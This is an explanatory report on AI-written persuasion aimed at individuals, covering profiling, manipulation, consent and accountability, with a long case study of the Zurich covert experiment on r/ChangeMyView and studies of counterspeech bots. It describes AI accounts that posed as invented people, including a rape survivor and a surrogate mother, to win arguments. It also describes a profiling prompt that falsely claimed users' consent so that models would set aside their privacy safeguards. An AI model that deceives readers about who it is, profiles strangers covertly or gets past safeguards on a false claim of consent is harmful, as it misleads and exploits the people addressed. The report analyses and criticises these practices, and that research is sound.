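# AI-written persuasion aimed at individuals: manipulation, consent and accountability

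## How a model writes a message for one person, and what manipulation and consent mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most people use them for answers, drafts and code, but an organisation can also use one to write messages meant to persuade, in the neutral sense of changing what somebody believes or does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on such messages in public health, politics, online shopping, misinformation and charitable fundraising.

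A system can send everyone the same message, or it can tailor the message to one person by using that person's traits, history or stated views. Tailoring raises questions about whether the message manipulates its reader, whether the reader agreed to any of it, and who is accountable for the result. The answers depend a good deal on what happens between finding a person and posting a reply.

### From a post to a reply

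The operator, the person or organisation that deploys a model, first needs a target. A moderation system might scan a forum for comments that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks as toxic. A campaign might look for people who sound undecided. The operator of a chatbot doesn't have to search, because the person has already come to it.

Next the system gathers text. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example built for Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. The system writes counterspeech, which challenges a hateful or toxic post with a reply instead of removing it. Besides the toxic comment, it can take in up to two earlier messages from the thread and ten of the commenter's past posts.

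Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, worked with r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. They had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the person who posted each opinion, and about 19,000 in the largest case. Most of that history is irrelevant to any given argument, so they trained a model to write queries to search it. For a post about healthcare policy, the model might search for whether the person puts individual autonomy ahead of collective benefit, which the post may leave out.

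A second model then condenses the search results into a profile. Cima and colleagues had theirs summarise twenty past messages as a description of writing style, favourite vocabulary and main interests. Park and colleagues aimed theirs more directly at persuasion by training it to prefer the profiles that best helped a third model predict which comments would earn a delta. When Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made the predictions, profiles raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) from 0.33 to 0.47. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, they raised it only from 0.25 to 0.28. Knowing someone's history therefore helps a model predict what will persuade them, but the predictions are still poor.

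Models do better at guessing who somebody is. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the comments of about 2,000 Reddit users and had it label each user as Republican or Democrat. Using only comments on non-political topics, it reached an F1 score of 0.80 when the researchers pooled the texts on which it reported most confidence, and about 0.61 on a person's comments from a single subreddit. Random guessing would give 0.5. The researchers picked users whose comments had won approval in r/Conservative or r/democrats. These users are committed partisans, so the score would probably be lower for people with weaker loyalties.

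A profile of this sort mixes facts the person stated with conclusions they never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) calls the first memory and the second inference. In its example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave, and from that one request a model can plausibly infer something about her job, her health and how she gets on with the manager.

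The system then puts the profile, the thread and the operator's instructions into the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. The system prompt contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, express personalisation as a formula. An ordinary model assigns a probability to each next word given the words so far, p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁). A personalised model also conditions on the user, Uᵢ, which gives p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ). An operator can personalise a model by training it further on an individual's feedback or by connecting it to a store of personal records, but using a prompt is simplest because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

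The model may produce several drafts, and a filter chooses among them. An operator could keep the draft with the highest predicted chance of persuading, which is one use Park and colleagues envision for their predictor. The operator could also discard drafts that look manipulative, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposes classifiers to identify them. The system then posts the text from an account or shows it in a chat window, with or without a notice that a machine wrote it. If the person replies, the model uses the reply to draft the next message.

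### An invented example

In this invented example, people on a town's discussion forum are arguing about closing a street to cars while children arrive at a primary school. One resident cites a trial in the next town, where traffic fell. Another asks where the nurses from the clinic would park. A man then writes, "Only an idiot would believe those numbers. None of you has done a real day's work."

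A system given only a person's comment can produce a generic reply, such as "Please keep this respectful. Insults make it harder for people to hear each other." The same reply would fit many other comments.

If the prompt includes the two earlier messages, the system can write a contextualised reply, which is tailored to the conversation but not to facts about the man: "The numbers come from one trial in another town, so it's fair to doubt them. What would you want counted here before you'd trust the result? People are more likely to answer that if you leave out 'idiot'."

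Suppose the system also collects his last twenty comments. He has mentioned in a drivers' forum that he starts a delivery round at five in the morning. Elsewhere he has complained about a parking fine and written that his daughter has just started school. The system records these facts in a profile and infers that he distrusts the council and worries about his daughter's safety. A tailored reply might read: "Anyone who's out with a van at five should have a say in which streets close. The trial didn't count deliveries separately from the school run. Push them on that, and drop the 'idiots', because it gives them an excuse to ignore you."

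Cima and colleagues call both of the last two kinds "contextualized", and name them "adapted" and "personalized". This report keeps "contextualised" for the reply fitted only to the conversation, because the difference matters for consent. The man posted his comment for the people in that thread, and anyone answering him would have read what came before it, but they would not ordinarily have gone through his posts to other drivers.

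### What targeted advertising could not do

Advertisers have aimed messages at narrow groups for years. Many people became aware of the practice in 2018 through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data. That targeting required large datasets and specialists to build models from them, but Lee and colleagues point out that a simple prompt can now do the profiling. The older technique mostly chose which of several finished advertisements a person would see. Noels and colleagues describe a shift from software that selects and presents content people have written to software that writes the content for the reader.

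A model can also respond to objections, which an advertisement cannot do. If one argument fails, the model can try another in the next message. El-Sayed and colleagues give this as one reason to treat the risk as new. Another is that, over a long series of conversations, persuasion can proceed in steps too small to notice.

Once the system exists, each further message costs almost nothing to write, but getting someone to read it can still be expensive. Noels and colleagues report an estimate that chatbots persuade voters about as well per person as video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot limits how widely a campaign can use them. That cost largely disappears where people are already in a conversation, on a forum or with an assistant they use every day.

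Outsiders can inspect little of what a model writes to individuals. A journalist can keep a leaflet or record a broadcast, but a private chat leaves no public copy, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that no human reviews most exchanges between users and these systems. Anyone can read a reply on an open forum, but it doesn't show the profile used to write it or what the same system wrote to other people. Experiments disagree on whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive.

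### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or other incentives nobody could resist, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They define persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion tries to convince by offering "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation tries to convince by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their control over it.

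The tailored reply to the van driver passes this test because it gives him a reason that he can check and that is relevant to the dispute. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and they treat some of it as part of reasoning with people. For example, it makes sense to argue for rest when talking to someone with a history of burnout, and an argument doesn't count as rational persuasion if it is in a language the listener can't follow.

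The same profile would support a different reply: "Your little girl walks down that street. If you get this blocked and a car hits her, you'll have to live with that." Here the system uses an inferred fear to distract him from how likely an accident is. It could address the same fear legitimately by giving the street's accident record and leaving him to weigh it. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. A third version might open, "I drive a van too, and I've come round to the closure." Because a model doesn't drive a van, this is deception, the special case of manipulation in which the speaker plants a false belief.

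Real messages often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Identifying which parts of a message are manipulative is usually more informative than classifying the whole message.

They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if the outcome is good, so the frightening reply wrongs the van driver even if he becomes more polite. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still have a bad outcome, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal and neither party knows the child is allergic to it. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, focus mainly on the outcome.

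Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) returned to these definitions two years later in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In some conversations they instructed a Gemini model to use particular manipulative techniques, and in others they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Whether a message changes someone's beliefs or behaviour is therefore poor evidence of whether it was manipulative.

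The 2026 definitions differ from the 2024 ones in two ways that matter for automated replies. First, under the 2026 definition, manipulation "deliberately" circumvents a person's reasoning, whereas the 2024 definition depends on what an output is likely to do. The 2024 definition is easier to apply to a machine because nobody has to settle whether a model intends anything. Second, under the 2026 definition, rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. If a system gives only sound reasons but conceals that it is a machine and that it is meant to change the reader's mind, this covert persuasion counts as rational persuasion under the 2024 definition but not under the 2026 one. Philosophers also disagree about how much secrecy has to do with manipulation, so whether covert persuasion is manipulative depends on which account one adopts.

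### Informed consent, and consent to what

An honest message can still reach someone who never agreed to receive it. The standard American account of consent comes from the Belmont Report, issued in 1979 by a national commission on research ethics. The official text, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people about the procedure, its purpose, and its risks and benefits, and must offer them the chance to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. They must also make sure that people have understood. Consent is valid only if it is free of coercion and of undue influence, such as an excessive reward.

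Some experiments would fail if the subjects knew everything beforehand. The commissioners accept incomplete disclosure if the research cannot reach its goal without it, if the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan, where appropriate, to debrief subjects by telling them afterwards what the researchers did and why. They also say researchers must answer direct questions truthfully, which for an automated persuader would include "Are you a bot?"

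These conditions describe how a person consents, but not what they consent to. The bioethicist Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, describes consent as agreement to another party's doing something "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has agreed to it only as an examination. Similarly, agreeing to receive automated messages, agreeing to be profiled and agreeing to be experimented on are separate acts of consent.

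Anyone who posts on an open forum invites replies, so the van driver has in some sense agreed to be addressed. He presumably expected replies from other residents with opinions. It is debatable whether he also agreed to hear from a machine pursuing an operator's aim, and the answer depends partly on the forum's rules.

Profiling needs a separate agreement. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. Eighteen people willing to share their chat histories cannot represent the public. Still, their answers fit the pattern Eyal describes, in that permission for one party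 to draw a conclusion for one purpose did not carry over to another party with another purpose. Kirk and colleagues warn of "non-consensual categorisation of people", and think profiling is more likely when a system infers traits from cues than when it asks about them.

The commissioners define research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and they want any activity with an element of research to undergo review. A company that varies its messages to learn which ones work comes close to that definition. But the commission was writing about biomedical and behavioural research, and in a footnote it declined to set policy for "social experimentation", leaving that to a successor body. Consent also has recognised exceptions. American rules let review boards waive it for some studies of minimal risk, and Eyal observes that deceptive studies are ubiquitous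 in psychology. Researchers who did not obtain consent have not necessarily broken a rule, but they must show which exception covers them.

Withdrawal also works differently in each case. The van driver can block an account that addresses him. He can delete his old comments, but a profile already built from them remains until the operator deletes it. He cannot leave an experiment that he does not know about, and a debriefing would tell him only after it was over.

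### Who answers for the message

"Responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking moral responsibility, which concerns who was at fault, from forward-looking moral responsibility, which concerns what someone ought to do from now on. Legal liability covers only what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages or a fine. People can behave badly without breaking any law, and a company may be liable for something its directors knew nothing about.

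Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the person who received a manipulative message, the most important consequences may be repairs, such as a correction or the deletion of a profile.

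In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. This rules out blaming the model but leaves the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame another. The people who might be responsible for an automated message fall into four roles.

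| Actor | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train the model, which uses to forbid, which safeguards to build in |
| Operator | Whom to target, what data to gather, what goes into the system prompt, whether to say that a machine is writing |
| Platform | Who may run automated accounts, what data they can collect, which records to keep |
| User | What to ask the model for, and whether to pass the result on |

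One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a company trains a model and runs it on its own social network. "User" can also mean people in different positions. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a message that will sway a neighbour, and then sends it, is an actor who shares responsibility. The van driver uses the forum but instructed no model, and the others owe him an explanation. If the reply carried no label, he has no reason to ask for that explanation. The operator knows what it put into the prompt, and the platform may know which accounts the operator ran, so in practice any inquiry has to start with one of them or with an outsider who has become suspicious.

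## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a group of researchers ran a system much like the one in the invented example on real people in r/ChangeMyView. This debate forum, which Park and colleagues also studied, has nearly four million members. Language models wrote comments for accounts that looked like those of ordinary members, in some cases after another model had gone through the history of the person being answered. Neither the people who received the replies nor the forum's volunteer moderators knew that language models were writing them. The researchers reported their results in a short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew.

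### How the system chose posts and wrote replies

The oldest model's training data covered events only through December 2023, so the system first discarded any new post that required knowledge of later events. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the groups similar in topic and reading difficulty.

In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post's title and text, so the replies responded to the post but were not tailored to the poster. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it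 would adopt the forum's style.

The system drafted sixteen replies to each post. A model then compared them in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left. A researcher checked comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the remaining reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes, usually around fifteen.

The profiles were less detailed than those that Cima and colleagues or Park and colleagues built. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, which had the model choose from six age bands and three political orientations, plus "unknown". The prompt listed clues such as regional slang or mentions of retirement. It also stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that the model therefore need not worry about ethics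 or privacy.

No user had agreed to anything. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (2025), Cory Alpert and David Adams of the University of Melbourne interpret the sentence claiming consent as an attempt to bypass the models' safety restrictions, and it is hard to see what else it was for. Whoever wrote it evidently understood that consent would make the profiling more acceptable. If a model's willingness to profile someone depends on what the operator tells it about consent, an operator can get past the safeguard by lying, which limits what a model developer can do.

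### The invented identities

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. In a thread about sexual violence against men, an account named flippitjiBBer posted as a man who had survived statutory rape at fifteen, with details of the woman's age and how she chose her victims. Another account wrote "as a Black man" to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third described working at a domestic violence shelter. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also found accounts posing as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* mentions an account that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

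In the surrogacy thread, the comment used an invented biography as part of its evidence. Someone unsure about banning surrogacy has good reason to listen to a woman who has been through it, but that reason disappears if she doesn't exist. This is deception under either of Google DeepMind's definitions, however good the comment's other arguments were.

Not every comment worked this way. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release as an archive. They used a Llama model to label each comment and checked a sample of its identity labels by hand. About 43% contained a first-person claim to a demographic, professional or experience-based identity. Many others simply argued, including one that praised the seasoning on Costco's chicken. Whether those comments manipulated anyone depends on whether hiding the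 speaker and the purpose is enough to count as manipulation, and the 2024 and 2026 definitions differ on that point.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46% of comments referred to the identity of the other person or of some group. This figure does not measure tailoring, because it includes passing mentions of teenagers and American tourists. The archive does not record which condition produced each comment. The Decoder suggests that the false biographies belonged to the personalised condition, but the draft does not support this. In that condition the model was given facts about the reader, but it could invent a biography for the speaker without them.

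### What the deltas measured

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas over the whole experiment, according to The Decoder. The draft covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers had commented on, because they dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
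| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were roughly equal, at about 160 posts each, the margin of error on that difference is around plus or minus 8 points. The experiment therefore cannot show whether profiling people, the most intrusive part of its design, helped, did nothing or slightly hurt. Controlled studies with larger samples are a better guide to the effect of tailoring.

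A poster may award a delta for reconsidering or modifying a view, so the change can be small. In a human discussion that the draft includes as an illustration, someone proposes higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. They award one delta to a commenter who raised factors they had ignored, and another to a commenter who would rather raise pay for all teachers. We cannot tell from either award how far the poster's view moved, or whether they still held the new view a week later. Members of this forum are also unusual in having volunteered to have their minds changed. On the other hand, the posters did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not awarding deltas to please a researcher, whereas participants in paid surveys may answer with that aim.

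Despite the apparently large gap between machines and humans, the human baseline in *Can AI Change Your View?* is too weak to support the paper's claim that the system surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness. The baseline consists of all human comments posted directly beneath an opinion, which the forum's rules require to challenge the view in some way. The researchers credited a human with a delta awarded at any point in the replies that followed, which if anything favours the humans. But they randomised only which of the three conditions a post received, and human members chose which posts to answer. The human average also includes hurried one-liners, while the system submitted the best of sixteen drafts. On a busy thread, dozens of human comments may compete for one or two deltas, which lowers the human rate however good the best comment is.

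The researchers anticipated some of this and controlled for how soon after the post a comment arrived. They also compared their conditions with individual members who had commented at least thirty times in the previous year, which is much fairer than comparing them with everyone at once. The personalised condition ranked in the 99th percentile of those members, and in the 98th among those who had already collected thirty deltas.

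A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded deleted posts, which made up more than half of the sample. It is unclear from the draft whether they also removed deleted posts from the human baseline. People who lose interest in an argument may be more likely both to delete their post and to award no delta. If none of the deleted posts had yielded a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, close to the rate implied by 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. That would still be more than double the human rate. Some unknown part of the remaining advantage may come from the accounts' ability to invent whatever life story suited the thread. Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters may have been bots.

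### Who answered for it

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's statement in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell anyone on the forum about the study until they had finished, and later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They still described the study to the moderators as approved and quoted an approval number.

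The university explains that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval from an official committee only for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, so it probably does not cover a study of online argument. The faculty committee could therefore raise concerns but not stop the study.

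The committee's review also relied on the researchers to return to it if their plans changed. The CMV Mod Team say the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that allows a group application before the details of each study are settled, and the moderators thought this invited abuse.

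The university's connection to the study is unclear. It told Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers and not the university. Yet it had already issued the principal investigator a formal warning, and the researchers had presented themselves to the moderators as a Zurich team with Zurich approval. This is the problem of many hands, and it arises here even without a machine, because the committee had advised, the university said that nobody there was involved at the time, and those who made the decisions were anonymous.

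The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had been approved, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee replied that it had investigated, had warned the principal investigator and would be stricter. It had no authority to prevent publication, and it did not think publication should be prevented, because in its view the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. The moderators found this response inadequate and told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

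Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. He said that Reddit had not known about the study. Its systems had nevertheless flagged some of the accounts. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers had started with 34 accounts, and that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them from other users within two weeks. The other 13 carried on for months. The draft's claim that no member ever raised a suspicion of AI is therefore evidence about human readers, but a poor guide to how easily such accounts get past a platform.

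By 29 April the university was telling journalists that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. Research Live reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the researchers had also apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They did not say what changed their minds, but the decision followed a few days of publicity and legal threats, after a month of private complaints had failed to bring it about.

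Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo in 2025 that the profiling of users concerned her. She said she had not opened a formal investigation and would first have to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. As of December 2026, no outcome appears to be public from her office, Reddit's demands or the university's internal inquiry. The known consequences are a warning to an unnamed person, the loss of the accounts and an unpublished paper.

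### Whether the researchers could do without consent

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, allows some studies without consent. It did not govern the Zurich study, but its conditions are typical. A review board may waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be carried out otherwise, and would not harm the subjects' rights and welfare through the waiver. Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Researchers who use identifiable private information must also need it in that form. Where appropriate, subjects must be given the relevant information afterwards.

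That list does not include social importance. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences includes it in its international guidelines for health research, but as an additional requirement, not a substitute for the others. People sometimes treat a platform's terms of service as a form of consent, and defenders of Facebook's 2014 experiment on the moods of more than 689,000 users could at least cite the company's data policy. The Zurich researchers could not make this argument because both Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules prohibited what they did.

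#### The argument from covert misuse

The researchers' main defence was that nobody can measure how well covert persuasion works if the participants know about it. In replies that Ho quotes, they argued that earlier experiments took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and could not capture how people behave when they don't suspect anyone is trying to persuade them. Propagandists will not ask for consent, and if they are already using these systems, platforms and legislators need to know how large the danger is, so somebody has to measure it under real conditions.

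Disclosure plainly affects how people respond, so a labelled trial might tell us little about an unlabelled campaign. For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers ran a fact-checking agent on YouTube from an account openly identified as AI. YouTube removed many of its early comments, probably because they contained links or disclosed that they came from a bot, and one user answered another comment with "CHATGPT" and some laughing emojis. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told Ho that the Zurich experiment had left him feeling violated, thought the researchers there meant well and were right about the challenge AI poses.

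This experiment was badly designed for its stated purpose. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, made the general point to Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." All three conditions were covert. Without a fourth group that received the same replies under an honest label, the researchers could not work out how much the concealment contributed, and the human baseline cannot show this either. They did show that thirteen accounts could argue on a busy forum for months, and they say no member objected. They also measured how often posters conceded a point. These findings are useful, but they are less than the experiment's defenders promise.

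#### Minimal risk

The researchers could say that posters on this forum ask for counter-arguments, and that their accounts added only 10 to 15 comments a day to about 7,000. A human also read every comment before it was posted. This defence is persuasive on most topics, because a stranger's disagreement about teachers' pay or roast chicken is an ordinary risk of being online.

The "low risk" description is much less persuasive for a thread about rape. Someone who had been assaulted might have read the false survivor's account, compared it with their own experience, or written back in confidence. In comments in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the description and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

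Human review does not help the defence. The reviewers knew that no account belonged to a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, so they knew the comments claiming those identities were false when they approved them. According to The Decoder, they also approved a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewers did not screen for deception, and their idea of harmful content was narrow.

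The rules on waivers mostly address harm to individuals, but much of the criticism concerned the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to provide for consulting communities for this reason. A commenter on Retraction Watch argued instead that the trust was already misplaced and the study only revealed this. But the forum's members had made a rule against undisclosed AI to keep that trust reasonable, and the researchers weakened the rule by breaking it, even if other people's bots were probably there already.

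#### Practicable alternatives

The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. According to Alpert and Adams, the company recruited testers to evaluate the replies. This method deceives no one, but the Zurich researchers could fairly answer that it measures something else, because the testers are not defending their own opinions in public.

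The Zurich researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission. For *Thread With Caution* (2022), researchers got the same moderators' agreement to test a tool for noticing and calming tense discussions, and wrote a public announcement with them. Knowing about that tool did not spoil the test, whereas knowing about a secret persuader would have. Still, the study shows that the moderators were open to experiments as well as to requests for data. They have said that they would have refused the Zurich experiment. A refusal would have made the study impossible on that forum, but that is different from making it impracticable to do with permission. A researcher who avoids asking because the answer would be no has not met the impracticability condition.

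One reader of Retraction Watch proposed a way to get consent without revealing the deception in advance, borrowed from the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. People can consent to a type of secret without learning the particular one. For example, forum members could have agreed to receive some deceptive replies at an unspecified time over the coming year and to learn the details later. Volunteers might be warier than other members, but their wariness would probably fade over several months.

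Researchers have since tested covert persuasion on people enrolled in a study. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied open persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations, and the AI was reliably more persuasive. Their study is much stronger evidence that models can out-argue people than the deltas from the Zurich experiment.

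Studies can also use deliberate falsehoods with participants' consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the model had tried to mislead received a structured correction before leaving. None of these designs reproduces an encounter with an unsuspecting stranger on a public forum, but they cover most of what the Zurich researchers wanted to find out. The case for waiving consent therefore rests on the fairly small part they don't cover.

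#### Debriefing

The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators, along with a list of accounts and the draft results. They left it to the moderators to tell everyone else, although they had every poster's username and could have written to them. The posters heard nothing for almost six weeks. The general announcement named thirteen accounts, so a poster who remembered one could work out what had happened. It did not tell individuals that a model had profiled them, or what it had guessed about them.

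A later experiment on Reddit also went ahead without users' consent. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave small awards to users between April 2025 and January 2026, with ethical approval from the London School of Economics. Some awards came from an account labelled as a bot and others from an automated account posing as a person. Each included a line of praise or a note saying the recipient had won a lottery. The researchers assigned the praise at random, regardless of what the recipient had written. They acknowledge that they did not obtain consent and that they used what they call a mild form of deception.

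Oda and colleagues took much stronger precautions than the Zurich researchers. They left out communities devoted to politics, mental health and self-help, screened each remaining post for sensitive subjects, and did not argue with anyone. They decided not to collect more data once it appeared that the awards did not benefit recipients. For debriefing, they plan a single public post listing their accounts. They reason that recipients are unlikely to remember one award among everything else they read. That argument is reasonable for a badge and a compliment, but it would not apply to a poster who had changed their mind about surrogacy because of a comment from an invented surrogate mother.

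## Automated replies to hateful posts: two field experiments on Twitter/X

The Zurich accounts argued with people about almost anything. Two other research teams also sent unrequested replies to strangers, on X (formerly Twitter), but they aimed to reduce hate speech, a goal far more people would support. Neither team used invented life stories to win arguments. For both reasons, their experiments are a better test of whether a good purpose can justify giving the recipients a false impression.

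Counterspeech, or replying to hateful posts, appeals to platforms and researchers because it leaves the posts up. Moderators sometimes remove legitimate posts, and users whose posts keep getting removed can move to a site with looser rules. Legal action is also often unavailable, because much hostile material is legal. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, sort replies into five kinds: those that appeal to empathy, give reasons or facts, remind people of norms, punish the offender with sarcasm or insults, and support the people under attack.

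Few people reply to hateful posts. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. Writing a reply takes time and can expose the person who posts it to abuse. A language model can write one in seconds for a few cents.

Bots were answering abusive posts before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Munger, in *This researcher programmed bots to fight racism on Twitter. It worked*, describes four accounts that answered racial slurs with a reminder that offensive words hurt real people. Each bot's effectiveness depended on its apparent race and number of followers. Science in Poland, a news service, describes a Reddit bot that appeared as an ordinary new user in a channel known for sexist comments and posted polite disapproval of them. Researchers were already presenting bots as people for a good cause.

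### A bot that answered attacks on Ukrainian refugees

In August and September 2023, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues ran a bot that answered Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Four times a day it collected new tweets, and a classifier picked out the hateful ones. The system randomly assigned each hateful tweet to receive a reply or no reply. GPT-4 drafted each reply using the three most relevant of 23 articles the researchers had vetted, such as a fact-check of the claim that Ukrainian children get priority for nursery places. A human reviewer then had 45 minutes to approve or reject the draft. The bot posted 753 replies, and another 729 tweets served as the control group.

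The reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the original tweet was not hateful. The classifier had raised no false alarms on its test data, but nearly one in five of the live tweets it flagged were false alarms. Some of these were complaints about a trade dispute over Ukrainian grain, a subject missing from its training data. Sixteen other drafts contained false or unverified statements.

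Podolak and colleagues measured engagement, which they defined as the number of new likes a tweet received divided by its number of new views:

E = Δlikes / Δviews

They started counting about fifteen minutes after the reply and stopped six days after the bot's last intervention. The p-value in the table is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable if the replies had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

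| Hateful tweets compared | Likes per view, no reply | Likes per view, with reply | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, at least 10 new views | 0.0346 | 0.0266 | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original tweets, at least 100 new views | 0.0365 | 0.0337 | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies to other tweets, at least 10 new views | 0.0331 | 0.0362 | +8% | 0.775 |
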